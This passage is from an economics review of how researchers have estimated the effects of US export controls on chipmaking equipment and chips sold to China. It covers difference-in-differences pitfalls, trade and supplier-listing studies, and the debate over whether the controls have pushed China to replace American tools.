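*T* is the outcome for the affected group, *C* is the outcome for the comparison group, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the controls. Suppose US exports of a controlled machine to China fall from $100 million to $90 million, while exports of the same machine to other countries rise from $100 million to $120 million. The estimated effect is −10 − 20 = −$30 million. For Allen's ratio, South Korea would be a natural comparison. If American toolmakers had shifted just as much toward supplying South Korea from foreign plants, controls on China probably wouldn't be the main cause of the shift.

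The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the controls. Researchers check whether the groups moved together before the controls began. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but it isn't proven.

With chipmaking equipment, export controls may affect the comparison group too. Allen argues that advanced machines China couldn't buy went to fabs elsewhere, and quotes ASML's chief financial officer as saying that the company bases its forecasts on world demand for wafers, wherever the fabs are. If $10 million of the machines sold to other countries in the example would otherwise have gone to China, the comparison group would have reached only $110 million. The true effect would then be −$20 million, not −$30 million.

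Early buying can distort the estimate even more. Suppose a country buys $100 million of machines a year and a ban will cut that to $80 million. Fab owners who see the ban coming move $30 million of purchases forward, so they buy $130 million in the year before the ban and $50 million in the year after. Comparing the two years gives a fall of 62%, about three times the true effect of 20%. A comparison group doesn't help, because countries that expect no ban have no reason to buy early. If buyers keep expecting new bans, as Chinese fabs have, early buying can instead make controls seem to have raised sales.

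Comparing sales to China with sales elsewhere is misleading when the two markets are at different points in the industry cycle. In 2023, customers outside China cut their spending while toolmakers shipped earlier orders to Chinese customers. Sales to China therefore rose relative to sales elsewhere, regardless of the controls' effect.

Subsidies also affect the comparison. China subsidizes new fabs, which raises its equipment purchases. The US CHIPS Act began doing the same in America in August 2022, two months before the big October export controls, and the Japanese and Dutch controls followed in 2023. Because these policies started so close together, Zhuo and Tiew, in *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, doubt that event studies can isolate the effect of any one of them.

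### What happened to trade after the US controls

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's research service, is the study that comes closest to the question of access. It uses monthly exports from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024, covering 32 six-digit HS codes from raw materials to chips and equipment. It examines four rounds of US controls that applied to China as a whole, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. It compares exports of the controlled products to China with exports of other products and exports to other countries.

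| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
|---|---|
| US chips | −21% |
| US equipment | no statistically significant effect |
| Equipment from the other exporters | +66% |
| Equipment from the EU | +139% |
| Equipment from Japan | +65% |

The 66% increase amounts to about $11.45 billion a year above the average before the controls. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that China turned to other suppliers because it feared tighter restrictions. The 21% fall in US chip exports is more straightforward, although it is an average over controlled and uncontrolled chips, which share a six-digit code.

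The equipment result is harder to interpret. If China were replacing American machines, US exports should have fallen as other countries' exports rose, but the study found no clear fall, so the increase looks more like additional buying. It became visible around June 2023, about eight months after the US controls of October 2022 and just before Japan's controls took effect in July and the Dutch controls in September. Chinese fabs had good reason to rush their orders from those two countries, and a rush would appear in the study's estimate as an effect of the US rules.

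Chinese subsidies are a problem for the same reason. The researchers' statistical adjustments remove monthly changes in a country's overall trade with China and monthly changes in its exports of each product to the world. They can't remove a change in China's demand for one type of product, such as a rise in demand for equipment from a wave of subsidized fabs. Bonnet and colleagues think that long-planned industrial policy probably supported the growth of China's chip production in those years.

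The "other exporters" include Singapore, where the American companies Applied Materials and KLA build machines. Singapore's equipment exports rose, so part of the apparent switch away from American suppliers may have been American companies shipping from factories abroad instead of from the United States.

US export controls can also reduce other countries' exports. Bonnet and colleagues found that Taiwan's exports of chips and equipment fell after the US measures, and they cite earlier work by Ando and colleagues showing that Japan exported fewer high-end chips to China after Washington listed Huawei. Both declines would make sense if US rules reached foreign companies that use American technology.

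### What listings did to American suppliers

Trade data can't show how an individual company is affected when the US government adds a Chinese entity to its restricted lists. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, matches those lists with a commercial database of suppliers and customers, then studies American companies whose Chinese customers had been listed.

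The first part is an event study of share prices, covering 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. The researchers estimate how each share normally moves with the market and a few other common factors, using data from 150 to 50 days before the listing. They use this estimate to predict the share's returns around the listing, then add up the differences between actual and predicted returns.

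Suppliers' shares fell 2.5% more than predicted over the 20 days after a listing, a loss of $857 million for the average company and about $130 billion in total. The shares didn't clearly fall in the ten days beforehand, so news of the listings doesn't seem to have leaked much. But if investors had been expecting controls for months, share prices would already have reflected part of the loss. The total also leaves out companies whose customers weren't listed. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that mutual funds holding affected shares responded by selling shares of exporters to China.

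Share prices reflect what investors expect, so the second part looks at what happened to the businesses. It uses a version of difference in differences with a separate comparison for each round of listings, from three years before to three years after. It compares each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also export to China but whose customers had not yet been listed. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to these companies, while their investment didn't change significantly.

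The suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that weren't on any list. They ended 50–75% more of those relationships than expected and formed 60–68% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. They didn't make up for this with new customers in the United States or allied countries. The suppliers may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one, or would soon be listed itself.

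One choice in the method could exaggerate the losses. When the government listed the same Chinese customer several times, the annual comparisons include the supplier only if the first listing also brought the largest drop in the supplier's share price. This leaves out 17 of the 156 suppliers, presumably ones that the first listing hurt less. Crosignani and colleagues report similar but noisier results with all 156 included.

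These results mostly concern listings of individual companies before October 2022, across electronics, telecommunications, transport and other sectors. They don't measure what the later China-wide chip controls cost toolmakers, which had more business in China to lose but went on to make record sales there.

The researchers also found that listed Chinese companies lost American suppliers but formed more relationships with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue rose at suppliers from other countries that already sold to the listed companies. This is fairly direct evidence that listing a company pushes it toward substitutes. It doesn't show that the substitutes are as good, because a count of relationships gives a maker of screws the same weight as a maker of lithography machines.

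### An older rule with a better comparison group

Export controls usually cover a narrow set of unusual goods, so it's hard to find similar uncontrolled goods to compare them with. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 six-digit HS products, some of them semiconductors, but officials dropped 18 after a review, leaving 59. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

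Imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to their earlier average, and total imports of these goods fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers didn't fill the gap. Affected importers raised their research spending by 49.1% and filed 41.3% more patent applications. Chinese companies that supplied them with the controlled goods filed more than four times as many applications for related patents as before.

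Han and colleagues found a similar split using different data. Sanctions hurt the targeted Chinese companies and their customers, but companies further up the supply chain became more productive and more original in their innovations.

The 18 products dropped from the list are a better comparison group than most studies have, but officials didn't choose them at random. One reason to drop a product was that China could easily buy it elsewhere, so the products that stayed on the list were harder to replace. That may be why China's imports of them from all countries fell so much.

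Chinese policy is another possible explanation for the patents. In 2006, a year before the rule, China's government adopted a long-term science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. If the plan favored the controlled technologies more than the dropped ones, Liu and colleagues would attribute some of the plan's effect to the American rule. A firm can also apply for a patent without having built a machine that works in a fab.

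Zhuo and Tiew simulate a comparison group instead of looking for a real one. They use data on contract chipmaking from 2004 to 2015, before most of the recent policies, to estimate manufacturers' costs and customers' preferences. They then simulate one of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs, Fab 14, with no industrial policies, with US export controls alone, with Chinese tax subsidies alone, and with both. In every case, locating the fab in the United States instead of Taiwan cuts TSMC's profit by $1.6–1.8 billion. The simulations separate the effects of policies that were introduced together, but only if manufacturers and customers still behave as they did in 2004–2015. The model also estimates TSMC's profits rather than China's access to chips.

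### Did the controls push China to replace American machines?

Two CSIS papers give nearly opposite answers. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, November 2024) says that US controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American equipment. One strategy, which the paper calls "design-out", is to replace American machines with similar ones from China or a third country. The other, "design-around", is to find ways to make chips without the controlled type of machine.

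Their evidence is mainly a survey of who makes what, along with the growth of Chinese toolmakers and the new business that third-country companies have won in China. They see the greatest risk in deposition, etching, inspection and measurement, and testing, where American companies are strong but have capable rivals. In atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time, the Dutch company ASM International has more than half the market. A Chinese fab can therefore drop an American supplier even if no Chinese company makes a good enough machine. They are more favorable to controls on EUV lithography, where China has no alternative supplier.

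Reinsch and colleagues argue that the damage also spreads to older types of equipment. Chinese fabs want to be ready for more restrictions, and some suppliers avoid American technology even where it's legal because the rules are complicated and the penalties high. American toolmakers then lose revenue that would have paid for research. Two toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the paper, which is a reason to check its evidence carefully.

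The best reply is that China wanted to replace foreign equipment long before the controls, as Allen argues in a paper that had funding from the RAND Corporation. Besides the 2006 plan, he cites the 2015 government roadmap, which called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm production by 2020 and 30% for 20–14 nm by 2025. The toolmaker AMEC received money from China's state chip fund in 2015. He also mentions $1.3 billion of state support for Naura in 2021, but that is weaker evidence because the United States had restricted ZTE, Huawei and SMIC by then.

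Allen's other main evidence is sales data from company accounts. He finds that the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are partly estimated. He would have expected to see a shift in these data if Chinese fabs were abandoning American machines. He also collected data on research spending by eight listed Chinese toolmakers, which grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

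The sales figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because high sales and design-out can easily happen together. Allen thinks sales probably grew because Chinese fabs stockpiled machines before the next round of controls. Fabs that hoard American machines because they expect to lose access to them also have a strong reason to look for replacements. Applied Materials' China revenue fell by 16% in fiscal 2025, after Allen's data end.

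The slowdown in research spending is also weak evidence, because growth rates tend to fall as companies get bigger. If a toolmaker raises its research spending from $100 million to $200 million and then to $350 million, the growth rate falls from 100% to 75%, even though the second increase is larger.

The best piece of evidence for Reinsch and colleagues' mechanism is in Allen's paper. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it was reacting to what had happened to other companies.

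Allen accepts that controls made China more eager to replace foreign equipment, but he distinguishes this from its ability to do so. Until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could generally buy American components and hire American experts. The later controls cut off much of that help, which should have made their machines harder to improve. So the controls could have increased demand for Chinese machines while slowing the companies that make them, and neither paper measures which effect was larger.

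Estimates of China's self-sufficiency ratio are too rough to show whether export controls speed up its replacement of foreign tools. Estimates for 2023 alone range from 9.6% to 15%, a gap about two-thirds as large as the increase that the House Select Committee reported from 2020 (6%) to 2023 (14%). A consistent series for each type of machine would be much more useful. If controls speed up replacement, Chinese toolmakers should gain share faster in the types of machine that Washington restricted than in equally difficult types that it did not. Allen cites a 2024 Bernstein review that found China's progress depended more on how complex a technology was than on whether controls applied to it. But that review compared whole sectors, such as chip design and equipment, which differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of controls.
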